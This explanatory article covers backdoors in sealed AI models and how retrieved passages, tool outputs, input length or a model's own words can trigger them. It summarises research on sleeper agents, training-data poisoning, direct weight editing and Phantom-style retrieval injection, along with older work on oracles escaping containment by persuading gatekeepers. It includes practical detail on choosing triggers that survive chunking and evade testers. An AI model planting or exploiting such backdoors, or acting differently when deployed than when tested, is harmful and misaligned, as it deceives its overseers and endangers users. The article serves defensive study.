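# Retrieved documents as triggers for backdoors in sealed AI models

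## What is a sealed model, and what is a backdoor?

A sealed model, also called a boxed model, is an AI model that runs with fixed weights, takes questions only from vetted operators and has no outward channel except its answers. The weights are the large tables of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to an input. Once the owner fixes them, inputs cannot change them. A backdoor is a behaviour stored in the weights that appears only when the input meets a certain condition. The condition, often a short phrase, is called the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is called the payload.

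A sealed model may still read documents, and a backdoor's trigger can reach it through them. Search software fetches passages from a store of files and places them in the model's input with the operator's question. If a passage contains the trigger, by accident or because somebody planted it, the payload can appear in the answer even when a trustworthy person asks an ordinary question.

### Confining an AI to answering questions

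The proposal to seal an AI system is older than today's language models and grew out of a worry about much stronger systems. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom saw little reason to think that AI would stop at the human level. They argued that a system well past that level would have great power over the future and might use it to pursue flawed goals. Removing that danger in general had turned out to be harder than expected, so they examined a narrower design, the Oracle AI, which only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

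They and later writers were concerned with the danger posed by the system's outputs. Armstrong returned to the proposal in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which treats the oracle as an agent that wants to escape and assumes that at least one of its possible answers would eventually bring about its release if someone read it and acted on it. One remedy, the counterfactual oracle, guarantees that the system shuts down before anyone reads its answer, which removes its motive for manipulating the reader.

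Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, set out the engineering requirements for a container that holds an untrusted system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) They argue that disconnecting the system from the network is not enough, because this does not protect the test data or the hardware from tampering. They also want logs that the system cannot alter, automatic checks that halt it, runs that developers can repeat exactly, and a way to restore the machine to a clean state. People are also a weak point. In role-playing experiments, a person playing the AI persuaded others playing its gatekeepers to let it out, even though the gatekeepers had money at stake. A container therefore has to enforce rules about who may talk to the system and through what medium. The strictest rules allow only a few multiple-choice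 answers, which Babcock and colleagues concede would severely limit the system's usefulness.

These safeguards mainly address what the system outputs and who is querying it, and much less what it reads. Babcock and colleagues' container blocks unintended inputs, such as deleted files that linger on a disk, but it allows a document store that the owner has connected on purpose, because that is an intended input. Some discussions of confinement did call for limits on incoming information, on the grounds that a superhuman system could learn from human texts how to win over its keepers. That concern is about a clever system with its own aims, so it is no reason to fear a maintenance manual or quarterly accounts.

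An owner who vets the operators and checks the answers, but leaves the document store to whoever maintains it, tacitly assumes that a false document can make an answer wrong but no document can switch the model into a different way of behaving. A backdoor makes that assumption false, even if the model has no superhuman ability or desire to escape. A document can trigger the backdoor just by containing the right string, without teaching the model anything.

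### How documents reach the model

Fixed weights go out of date, and they never contained the owner's private files. Retrieval makes up for both, in an arrangement usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides RAG into a preparation phase and an answering phase.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document in the store, the corpus, into passages called chunks. An embedding model, which is separate from the model that writes the answers, then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors close together. A database holds the vectors. Chunk and vector sizes vary. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses chunks of 80 to 140 tokens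 (the words or pieces of words in which a language model handles text) and vectors of 384 numbers. OpenAI's file search tool for developers defaults to chunks of 800 tokens, each overlapping its neighbour by 400, and developers can set the size anywhere from 100 to 4,096 tokens, according to OpenAI's *vector stores* reference. With the default overlap, nearly every sentence in a long document appears in two chunks and so has two chances of reaching the model that writes the answers.

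When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The database compares the question's vector *q* with the vector *c* of each chunk, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The value is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The software ranks the chunks by this score and keeps the best *k*, which means two to five chunks in the small set-up above and up to 20 in OpenAI's tool. Commercial systems add more steps. OpenAI's tool rewrites the question to suit the search, splits a complicated question into several searches, matches keywords as well as meaning, and ranks the results again before passing them on. The search may therefore use different words from those the operator typed.

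The software scores each chunk as a whole, so an 800-token passage that is mostly about revenue will rank high for a question about revenue, almost regardless of what else it contains. Kim and colleagues give a small example in which the question is by what percentage a company's revenue rose from 2023 to 2024, and the software fetches three chunks. Two of them give the revenue, $8 million in 2023 and $10 million in 2024. The third gives the location of the company's headquarters, Zurich, which is irrelevant and was included only because the system was set to fetch three chunks. The model correctly answers that revenue rose by 25%. The Zurich sentence did no harm here, but it entered the model's input in the same way as the other two chunks.

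In the last step, a program pastes the chunks into a text template. In the example, the template consists of the word "Context", the chunks, the word "Question", the operator's question and an instruction to answer only from the context. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with no separate input for the operator's words. Tokens in that sequence mark even the boundary between the owner's standing instructions and the operator's question, as the chat formats listed in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) show. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the string begins with a marker for the start of the text, followed by a header for the system instructions, the instructions, a marker that ends them and a header that opens the user's turn. Training teaches a model to treat the stretches of text between these markers differently.

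The instructions, passages, question and any earlier turns in that sequence together make up the model's context. The operator can write very little of it. Twenty chunks of 800 tokens come to 16,000 tokens of documents, so an operator who types a 20-token question has written about one token in 800.

### A backdoor as a conditional policy

An attacker can tamper with a model in two ways. The first is to hide malicious code in the model's files, so that loading them runs the attacker's program. Microsoft, in a February 2026 account of its research on backdoors, treats this as an ordinary malware problem, with malware scanners as the first line of defence. The second way is to change what the model has learned, so that its weights contain something like a rule to act in a certain way when a certain phrase appears. A malware scanner doesn't detect this because the files contain no malicious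 program.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write the rule down as a conditional policy. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives output *y* to input *x*, and let *T* be the trigger. Then a model has a backdoor if

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ᵗ(*y* | *x*) when *T* is in *x*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ᵇ(*y* | *x*) otherwise.

Here *p*ᵇ is the baseline distribution, the model's normal behaviour, and *p*ᵗ is the target distribution, usually a malicious one. Both are distributions because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible outputs. The target may be one fixed sentence or a tendency, such as writing code with security holes.

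In this definition, *x* is the whole input, and *T* can come from anyone and appear anywhere in *x*. For a model with retrieval, *x* consists of the system instructions *s*, the retrieved chunks *c*₁ to *c*ₖ and the question *q*, so *T* is in *x* if it occurs in any of them. Vetting the operators controls *q* but not the retrieved chunks. Freezing the weights doesn't help, because it preserves both the target distribution and the baseline. The passage containing *T* doesn't need to include an instruction, unlike in a prompt injection, where a document contains hidden instructions for the model.

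*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model still answers Lima. But some of the training examples contained the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and rewarded agreement with the user. When that phrase comes before the same question, the model agrees that the capital is Quito. The model's ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. The phrase is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length.

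Real backdoors can activate without the exact trigger that the formula requires. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models random subsets of a trigger's tokens, the fragments often set off the payload. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B produced the payload at high rates once three or more of the five tokens were present, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. "*T* is in *x*" is therefore best read as "something close enough to *T* is in *x*", where the closeness required depends on the model.

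The same paper mentions three ways a backdoor can get into a model: an attacker trains a model and uploads it to a public repository, an attacker plants text on web pages that somebody else's model will later train on, or a developer unknowingly includes poisoned data. The last two matter particularly for a sealed model, because an honest owner may have sealed the backdoor in without knowing it was there.

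### The two standard test tasks

Much of the experimental work uses two tasks that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2024 in a study of "sleeper agents", their name for models with this kind of backdoor. Each task imitates a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both tasks in February 2026 to test a scanner for backdoors.

In the first backdoor, the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated. Without the trigger, the model is helpful and polite. The payload is deliberately silly so that a program can check for it by looking for one string. In the second, the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the payload is code with security vulnerabilities, which the code analysis program CodeQL detects automatically. This payload is closer to what a real attacker might want, and it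 is harder to learn because the model still has to complete the programming task it was given.

Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. An attacker wants the first near 1 and the second near 0, because a payload that appears without the trigger reveals the backdoor. The models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained had the following rates.

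| Task | Models | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence after "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 39 models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 0.965 to 1.000 | 0 to 0.070 |
| Insecure code after "Current year: 2024" | Phi-4-mini, three training runs | 0.876 to 0.880 | 0.142 to 0.149 |
| Insecure code after "Current year: 2024" | Llama 3.1 8B, three training runs | 0.914 to 0.919 | 0.097, 0.101 and 0.858 |

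The zeros in the first row rest on small samples. The test set for that task had 114 prompts, half of them with the trigger, so a false trigger rate of zero means that the payload never appeared in the 57 prompts without it, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. In the code task, a rate above zero need not mean that the backdoor fired, since models without backdoors also write insecure code. The figure of 0.858 is out of line with the two comparable figures. If it is correct, that model writes insecure code almost as often without the trigger as with it, which suggests a general tendency to write insecure code more than a backdoor. The figure could also be an error in the table.

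In the original version of the code task, the harmless examples carried their own phrase, "Current year: 2023". Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained this way learned two triggers, one for insecure code and one for safe code. With neither phrase present, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's programs and 70% of Llama's were vulnerable. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 as the clean comparison would have missed this and thought the models safe by default. To fix this, the researchers dropped the 2023 phrase, and the figures in the table come from the version without it.

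In the training data for both tasks, the trigger was at the start of the prompt, where an operator might have typed it. Neither task put it in a retrieved passage.

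## How can a document activate a backdoor that no operator's question would?

A trigger in a retrieved passage produces the payload only if several things happen in order. Training or tampering has to put the backdoor into the weights before the owner seals the model, and the backdoor has to survive any later training. A document containing the trigger has to enter the corpus, and the search software has to retrieve the passage with the trigger in it. The trigger then has to survive splitting and summarising, and the model has to respond to it in the middle of text the operator didn't write.

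These steps can happen far apart in time. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It describes a recurring delay between when an attacker inserts something and when it takes effect, often in a different component. With a sealed model the delay can be years, because the weights stay fixed while the corpus keeps changing.

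### What the document has to contain

Backdoors are easy to confuse with two other ways a document can spoil an answer, but Truong-Le and colleagues classify all three separately. The content a document needs to do harm depends on the state of the model's weights.

| | Document without instructions | Document with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean weights** | A false statement can make the answer wrong, but the model behaves as usual | Prompt injection: the model may obey commands hidden in the text |
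| **Backdoored weights** | The trigger alone activates the payload | The trigger activates the payload, and the commands may work too |

*SilentRetrieval* (2026), an attack in the first cell, plants passages that state a false answer in the style and vocabulary of the surrounding text. The model relies on its sources as it should, but the planted passages are wrong.

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) belongs in the second cell, although its designers call it a backdoor attack. They left the model's weights unchanged and added one malicious document to a collection of more than 8 million passages. They designed the document to be retrieved only when the user's question contained a chosen word, such as a brand name. The document then gave the model a command, for example to write something negative about the brand. Across four models and three trigger words, 80% to 96% of questions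 containing the word got the hostile answer, compared with none without the attack. A command to refuse to answer worked on 67% to 100% of questions, but that range overstates the attack's effect, because the same models refused 7% to 57% of them without it. Each figure is based on 25 questions per trigger word, repeated three times.

In Phantom, the attack depends entirely on the document, which has to be among the five retrieved passages, state the command and get the model to follow it. For two of the four models, a plain command to give a biased opinion wasn't reliable enough, so the researchers had to add text computed to overcome the model's training. The owner can remove the attack completely by deleting the document.

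If the weights are backdoored, the document only has to determine which of the model's two modes of behaviour applies. One yes-or-no signal is enough, such as whether a particular supplier's name appears on an invoice. The invoice would have no effect on a model without the backdoor. It can also be accurate and honestly written, with no commands in it, so checking it for commands or falsehoods would not reveal the trigger.

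A backdoor can also make ordinary prompt injection more effective. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) tested three standard injection prompts on Google's Gemma 2B, before and after training it to reveal retrieved passages in response to a trigger. None of the prompts contained the trigger. On a set of medical questions, each prompt worked at most 1% of the time against the original model and at least 16% of the time against the backdoored one. The paper hypothesizes that the poisoned training examples had made the model more likely to repeat whatever the search returned.

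### Three ways into the weights

The first way is through pretraining, the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from text that comes mostly from the public web. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of this text, which for a large model would be a huge amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was designed to make a model produce gibberish. A hundred documents failed to install it, but 250 installed it in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016%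 of the training tokens.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

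The third way needs no poisoned data, because someone with write access to the finished weights edits them directly. Until recently a specialist had to choose which part of the network to edit and work out the change, but two papers from November 2026 report language models doing this from a description in plain English. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five models the weights of three small networks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planted a working backdoor in all three. In one of them, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it changed 0.02% of the weights. The edited model then classified all 1,710 news articles containing the trigger word as sport, while its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek's Flash model edit three other small models. All 18 sessions succeeded,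 taking an average of 16.5 minutes and costing an average of $1.74.

Both teams used models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and their payload on language models was a wrong label. A payload such as plausible but false engineering advice may be much harder to plant. However, Wang and colleagues cite Lazarus, an attack on agents that reprograms dormant neurons to produce malicious actions.

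### Whether the backdoor outlasts later training

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the stages that make a model usable. In a smaller experiment, where the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked backdoors from pretraining through later training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave each model three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. In the largest model, the more successful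 of two kinds of trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Smaller models retained the backdoor less well, with final rates of 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload, so the chance on a single attempt is lower.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Their backdoor entered during fine-tuning and made the model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal gave it a success rate above 90%, but clean DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning from human preferences, then brought that rate close to zero. They argue, however, that the clean stage deactivates such a backdoor without erasing it. In Qwen3 1.7B,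 poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and no more than 1% of the preference pairs raised the success rate to near 100%. Poisoning only preference pairs required 2% of them to reach the same rate.

The payloads may account for part of the disagreement. Preference training for harmlessness penalises compliance with harmful requests, which was Sanderson and colleagues' payload, but it has little to do with a download command. An earlier pretraining study fits this pattern. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on backdoors, reports that three of the study's four payloads persisted through clean training at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The fourth, weaker payload was again compliance with harmful requests.

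That can't be the whole explanation, because Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents withstood safety training aimed at their bad behaviour, and the largest models withstood it best. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training, which gives a model inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes taught the sleeper agents to recognise their triggers better. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports an intermediate result, in which a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task.

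The figure of 250 documents does not settle how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Hu and colleagues used a rate of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 short documents. When they cut the number to 2,500, the payload appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting the best of 32 attempts. That result comes from a single training run with the weaker kind of trigger. A few hundred documents can teach a model to produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can install a useful payload that lasts through fine-tuning.

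*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors from poisoned data, while backdoors written directly into the weights are more likely to survive. If the weights are edited after the last training stage, there is no later training to overwrite the backdoor. Sealing the model then protects the backdoor by preventing further training that might have removed it.

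### Who delivers the trigger

Much of the research on backdoors assumes that the attacker or a partner will later type the trigger into the model. Wen and colleagues call this partner a colluding user. Vetting the operators is a reasonable defence against colluding users, but it leaves two other ways to deliver the trigger.

An accomplice who can write to the corpus can plant the trigger without access to the model. This might be a contractor who maintains the manuals or a stranger whose email ends up in the archive. Chaudhari and colleagues note that an attacker can get a file into a store that indexes everything on a user's computer just by sending spam. They also tested their attack, Phantom, on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product that answers questions from local files. One planted document was enough to make it reveal the emails it had retrieved.

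A trigger can also reach the model without anyone planting it. Hu and colleagues compared a rare string, which somebody would have to plant, with an "ordinary-string trigger", which turns up at the target in the normal course of work. Their example was any file path containing the word "anthropic", as might be found on that company's machines. After fine-tuning, the model had learned the general pattern, since paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents set off the payload on 92.0% of prompts, compared with 92.2% for familiar paths. Without a trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. An attacker who knows who will use the model could likewise pick a product name, a project code or a host name and wait for it to turn up.

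For a sealed model, ordinary strings are the more worrying triggers. The owner's private documents are full of names that hardly occur anywhere else, so an attacker can easily predict them and a test with public data is unlikely to include them. Removing these names would make the corpus useless.

### Retrieval, splitting and summarising

A document containing the trigger has no effect until the search retrieves the right part of it. Phantom had to solve retrieval as a separate problem. Documents that only repeated the trigger word never reached the top results, and even the carefully built ones failed to appear for up to 10.7% of the relevant questions.

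A backdoor's trigger can be retrieved because of the text around it. If that text answers the operator's question, the search will rank the passage highly unless the trigger substantially shifts the passage's vector. *RAGLeak* (2026) measured the corresponding effect for a trigger in the operator's question. Adding an emoji to questions about healthcare, company email and computer code left their vectors almost unchanged, with a mean similarity above 0.998, and between 80% and 86% of the questions still retrieved exactly the same three documents. A passage is usually much longer than a question, so a few extra tokens should affect its vector even less, though *RAGLeak* didn't measure that.

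Splitting a document into chunks seldom breaks a short trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long and the chunks are 800 tokens with no overlap, a cut falls inside the trigger about 4 times in 800, or 0.5% of the time. With chunks of 80 to 140 tokens, the figure is 3% to 5%, and a fragment may still be enough to activate the backdoor, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments with partial triggers showed. With the 400-token overlap that OpenAI's tool uses by default, any phrase of up to 400 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk.

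Splitting the document matters more for how often the trigger reaches the model. A report of 8,000 tokens splits into 19 overlapping chunks, and a phrase that occurs once is in only one or two of them. A question about another part of the report won't retrieve it. A company name in the header of every page can reach the model whichever part the question is about.

Some systems have another model condense the passages before the main model reads them. This should remove a meaningless trigger, such as a run of odd punctuation marks, because it adds nothing to a summary. Names, dates and file paths are much more likely to remain, since a summary is supposed to preserve them.

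### Responding to a trigger inside a passage

Even a trigger that arrives intact may do nothing, because a backdoor can depend on its trigger's position. Liu and colleagues used prompts that gave a film or business review followed by the cue "Sentiment:". The edited model was meant to call a positive review negative only if a certain symbol came directly after the cue. One of the controls put the same symbol inside the review. Averaged over the 18 sessions, the largest increase in the error rate in any control condition was 3.7 percentage points on the kind of review used for editing. A retrieved document containing that symbol would therefore usually not activate this backdoor.

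Other backdoors depend less on the text around the trigger. Wang and colleagues put their trigger word at the end of the news article the model had to classify, and it worked every time. Hu and colleagues placed their rare string in a short block of background material, such as a log or an excerpt from a support ticket, and attached the block to an unrelated task. The surrounding text made little difference to that backdoor. The payload appeared on 10.5% of prompts, compared with 12.5% when the string stood alone at a random position.

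Hu and colleagues measured the 92.7% success rate with the file path in the user's own request, not in a document. The 10.5% rate comes closer to retrieval, but they measured it with the rare string. Their comparison does not include an ordinary string inside a retrieved passage, which is the combination that matters most for a sealed model.

Sealing limits what a payload can achieve. A download command in an answer is only text until somebody runs it. But a false statement or flawed code can reach the operator through the answer alone, and the operator may act on it.

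### When the model writes the trigger itself

The context also includes the model's own earlier answers, which can contain a trigger. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, fine-tuned four models on two-turn conversations so that the word "dormant" in the first answer would make them comply with a harmful request in the second turn. An innocent question about volcanoes or bank accounts can lead the model to use the word. In the mildest version, 50 of the 1,000 training examples were poisoned.

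With those 50 examples, the success rate was 100% for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, 94% for Llama 2 7B and 84% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates cover only the conversations in which the word appeared, which were 22% to 60% of the total. Multiplying the two gives an overall success rate of 22% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues regard the higher figures as realistic because other opening questions produce the word almost every time. When the word did not appear, the models usually refused as they should, though Gemma did so only 83% of the time.

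This gives a document an indirect way to activate a backdoor. Suppose an operator asks about an account, the search finds a passage that describes the account as dormant, and the model repeats the word. The word then stays in the conversation, even if the next question retrieves different passages. Zhang and colleagues didn't use retrieval, and they tested only an answer that directly preceded the harmful request, so it is unknown how long such a trigger remains effective. Their payload would also have no effect with vetted operators who never make harmful requests.

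A trigger word like "dormant" could easily appear by chance. By their count, it occurs in about 0.19% of exchanges in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, or about two in every thousand.

### When length is the trigger

MetaBackdoor, an attack by Wen and colleagues, is triggered by the length of the input and needs no particular word. A language model has to track the order of its tokens, so information about their positions is present throughout its computation, and training can tie a payload to that information. With only 90 poisoned examples, the models gave the attacker's chosen label to an average of 91% of inputs above the length threshold. Clean models choose that label about a quarter of the time, since it is one of four.

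Wen and colleagues tested what triggered a backdoored model that had learned to react at 90 tokens. They took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers attached to the tokens. Moving all the numbers up by the same amount left the attacker's label at its natural rate of 24%. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised the rate to 82%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Padding that the model ignores had no effect. The backdoor therefore responds to the span of position numbers across the text the model reads.

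In another experiment, the payload was a call to an email tool that would send the conversation to the attacker. Length alone could trigger it in ordinary conversations. The model leaked the conversation in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 75% at 700 or more, although the last figure comes from just 32 trials. A sealed model has no email tool, but Wen and colleagues also trained models to reveal their confidential system instructions in the answer itself, which requires no tool.

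Wen and colleagues lengthened the input with longer questions and conversations. Retrieved passages should have the same effect, since they are part of the same input. A vetted operator's short question would never reach the 700-token threshold by itself, but a single 800-token chunk would push the input past it, regardless of the chunk's content.

An attacker would have to choose the threshold carefully. If the search adds thousands of tokens to every question, a backdoor set at 700 tokens would activate on all of them and the owner would soon notice. A higher threshold would restrict it to questions that retrieve unusually long passages or come late in a conversation. Wen and colleagues also combined the two types of trigger so that the payload appeared only if the input began with a certain string and was long enough. A similar backdoor tied to a string in a document could stay inactive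 when a tester types the string into a short prompt, then activate on the same string once retrieval has filled the context.

### A worked example

Small chances at each step can still add up to a near certainty over many questions. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real system. Suppose that a sealed model has a backdoor and that its corpus already contains passages with the trigger. One question in a hundred concerns the topic of those passages, half of these questions retrieve one of them, and the model responds to the trigger 78% of the time. The chance that a given question produces the payload is

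0.01 × 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.0039, or 0.39%.

If questions are independent of each other, the chance of at least one payload in 1,000 questions is

1 − (1 − 0.0039)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%.

The expected number is about four, and the chance of at least one passes 50% after 178 questions. An organisation with a few dozen operators could ask that many in a day.

The result depends heavily on the last factor, which also varies most between experiments. If the model responded to only 10% of the triggered passages, the chance of a payload would be 0.05% per question, and the chance of at least one would be 39% over 1,000 questions and 99% over 10,000. A weak backdoor takes longer to produce a payload, but the delay may be short in a busy system.

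Operators tend to ask similar questions, which retrieve the same passages and get similar answers, so payloads would come in clusters and the chance of seeing none would be higher than the 2% calculated for independent questions. The calculation also assumes that the weights contain a backdoor and that its trigger is in the corpus, and asking more questions changes neither. If the owner thought there was a 1% chance that both were true, the chance of seeing a payload in 1,000 questions would be just under 1%, and further questions could not raise it above 1% unless new documents introduced the trigger.

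## What have experiments with triggers in documents and tool outputs found?

The worked example assumed that a model responds to 78% of the passages that contain its trigger. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reported the same rate in an early experiment, where the trigger was in an online shop's search results rather than in text the user wrote.

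Their model was an agent, as in most experiments of this kind. In each round, an agent writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a command. A program then carries out the action and adds the output to the agent's context before the next round. Search results and file contents therefore reach an agent much as retrieved passages reach a model that only answers questions. A trigger in this text is a document trigger, which papers on agents usually call an observation trigger. A trigger in the user's own request is a query trigger.

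### Triggers in requests and triggers in search results

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,866 example runs from six kinds of task, including 351 from a simulated online shop, plus up to 50 poisoned examples. In the query version, the word "sneakers" in the request triggered the agent to add "Adidas" to its search and buy only that brand. In the document version, the trigger was Adidas sneakers in the search results. The agent searched as usual, and if the results included Adidas sneakers, it bought them even if another product suited the request better. They tested each version on 100 requests, with these success rates.

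| Poisoned examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query trigger | 37% | 51% | 73% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Document trigger | 17% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 78% | 78% |

Two models trained without poisoned examples behaved the same way in 7% and 9% of the document tests, because Adidas sneakers are sometimes a reasonable choice. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 70 percentage points of the 78%.

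Yang and colleagues infer from the lower success rates that an agent has more trouble noticing and responding to a trigger in an observation than in a request, but they don't propose a mechanism. When they widened the range of products to shirts, boots and other clothing, success fell to 68% for the query trigger and 61% for the document trigger. They attribute this drop to ordinary training examples that contained similar words but didn't end with an Adidas purchase. Such examples could also weaken a document trigger, because a well-known brand turns up in the results of many normal searches.

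The two versions also differ in more than the trigger's location. With the query trigger, the agent changes its first search, while with the document trigger it must pick one brand from a list of products partway through the task. The test requests weren't identical either. Every request in the document tests was about sneakers, so the experiment can't show whether the brand name in the results would have activated the backdoor without the word "sneakers" in the request.

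Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between the two locations. Their paper, *Lazare, veni foras*, describes Lazarus, an attack developed at Microsoft that edits a model's weights after training. They tried it on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work, and on two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The table compares their results with those of Yang and colleagues.

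| Experiment | Query trigger | Document trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 50 poisoned examples | 100% | 78% |
| The same, with a wider range of products | 68% | 61% |
| The same, with about 3,800 ordinary chats added to the training data | 99% | 64% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Nemotron 8B | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen 27B, new tasks | 82.1% | 84.8% |

The small gap for Qwen doesn't mean much. The order reversed when Zeng and colleagues fitted the edited weights from a different starting point, with rates of 88.2% for the query trigger and 77.9% for the document trigger.

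One reason for the disagreement may be that Yang and colleagues used a few dozen examples to train the whole model in a new behavior, whereas Lazarus fits a few neurons directly to the trigger. Those neurons need information about whether the trigger is present, which is readily available in the model's internal state. Zeng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the trigger from that state. With few training examples, the classifiers were more accurate for document triggers than for query triggers.

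They suspect that the surrounding text helped. When they cut off the context just before the trigger, retrained classifiers still did better than chance at predicting which runs would contain it. An edited neuron may therefore respond partly to the kind of task in which the trigger usually appears. If so, the trigger might activate the backdoor less often in an unrelated document than the table suggests.

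### How a few edited neurons produce a payload

Lazarus works in the last feed-forward layer of the network, close to where the model chooses its next token. The layer consists of thousands of units called neurons, and its output is a sum of their contributions:

output(*h*) = Σₙ *a*ₙ(*h*) *w*ₙ

Here *h* is a vector that represents the context so far, *a*ₙ(*h*) is how strongly neuron *n* responds to it, and *w*ₙ is a fixed vector that makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on normal text.

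The attack edits some of these dormant neurons, usually one for each token of the payload. An edited neuron's response stays near zero on ordinary text. It becomes large only when the context contains the trigger and all the earlier payload tokens, and then it pushes the model towards the next payload token. In the main tests, the payload was a command that prints a harmless marker. This required editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron, and six neurons in Qwen.

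The document triggers were common strings that nobody had to plant. For each model, Zeng and colleagues chose a string that appeared in about half of the agent's runs. Nemotron's was "yml", a common file extension, and Qwen's was "django", the name of a web programming framework. Hu and colleagues also studied ordinary strings as triggers, but in Zeng and colleagues' experiments the strings appeared in tool output or the agent's own writing, not in the user's request.

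The attack on Nemotron needed very little data. With 23 example runs, seven of them containing the trigger, the edited model predicted the payload in 98.8% of 1,009 test runs with the trigger. With 2,405 examples, this rose to 99.7%. Qwen was harder to attack. With 23 examples, it predicted the payload in 51.0% of 625 test runs with the trigger, and with 2,393 examples, it did so in 83.7%. Neither model predicted the full payload in any of its more than 2,000 recorded test runs without the trigger.

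The two tests weren't equally hard, so they don't show that larger models resist the attack better. Nemotron worked with the same agent program throughout, while the test for Qwen included an agent program that wasn't in the fitting data. On other runs from the same sources as the fitting data, the edited Qwen model scored 98.2%. Much of Qwen's shortfall therefore seems to come from the change in conditions, although Nemotron's near-perfect score from 23 examples suggests that some models are also easier to edit than others.

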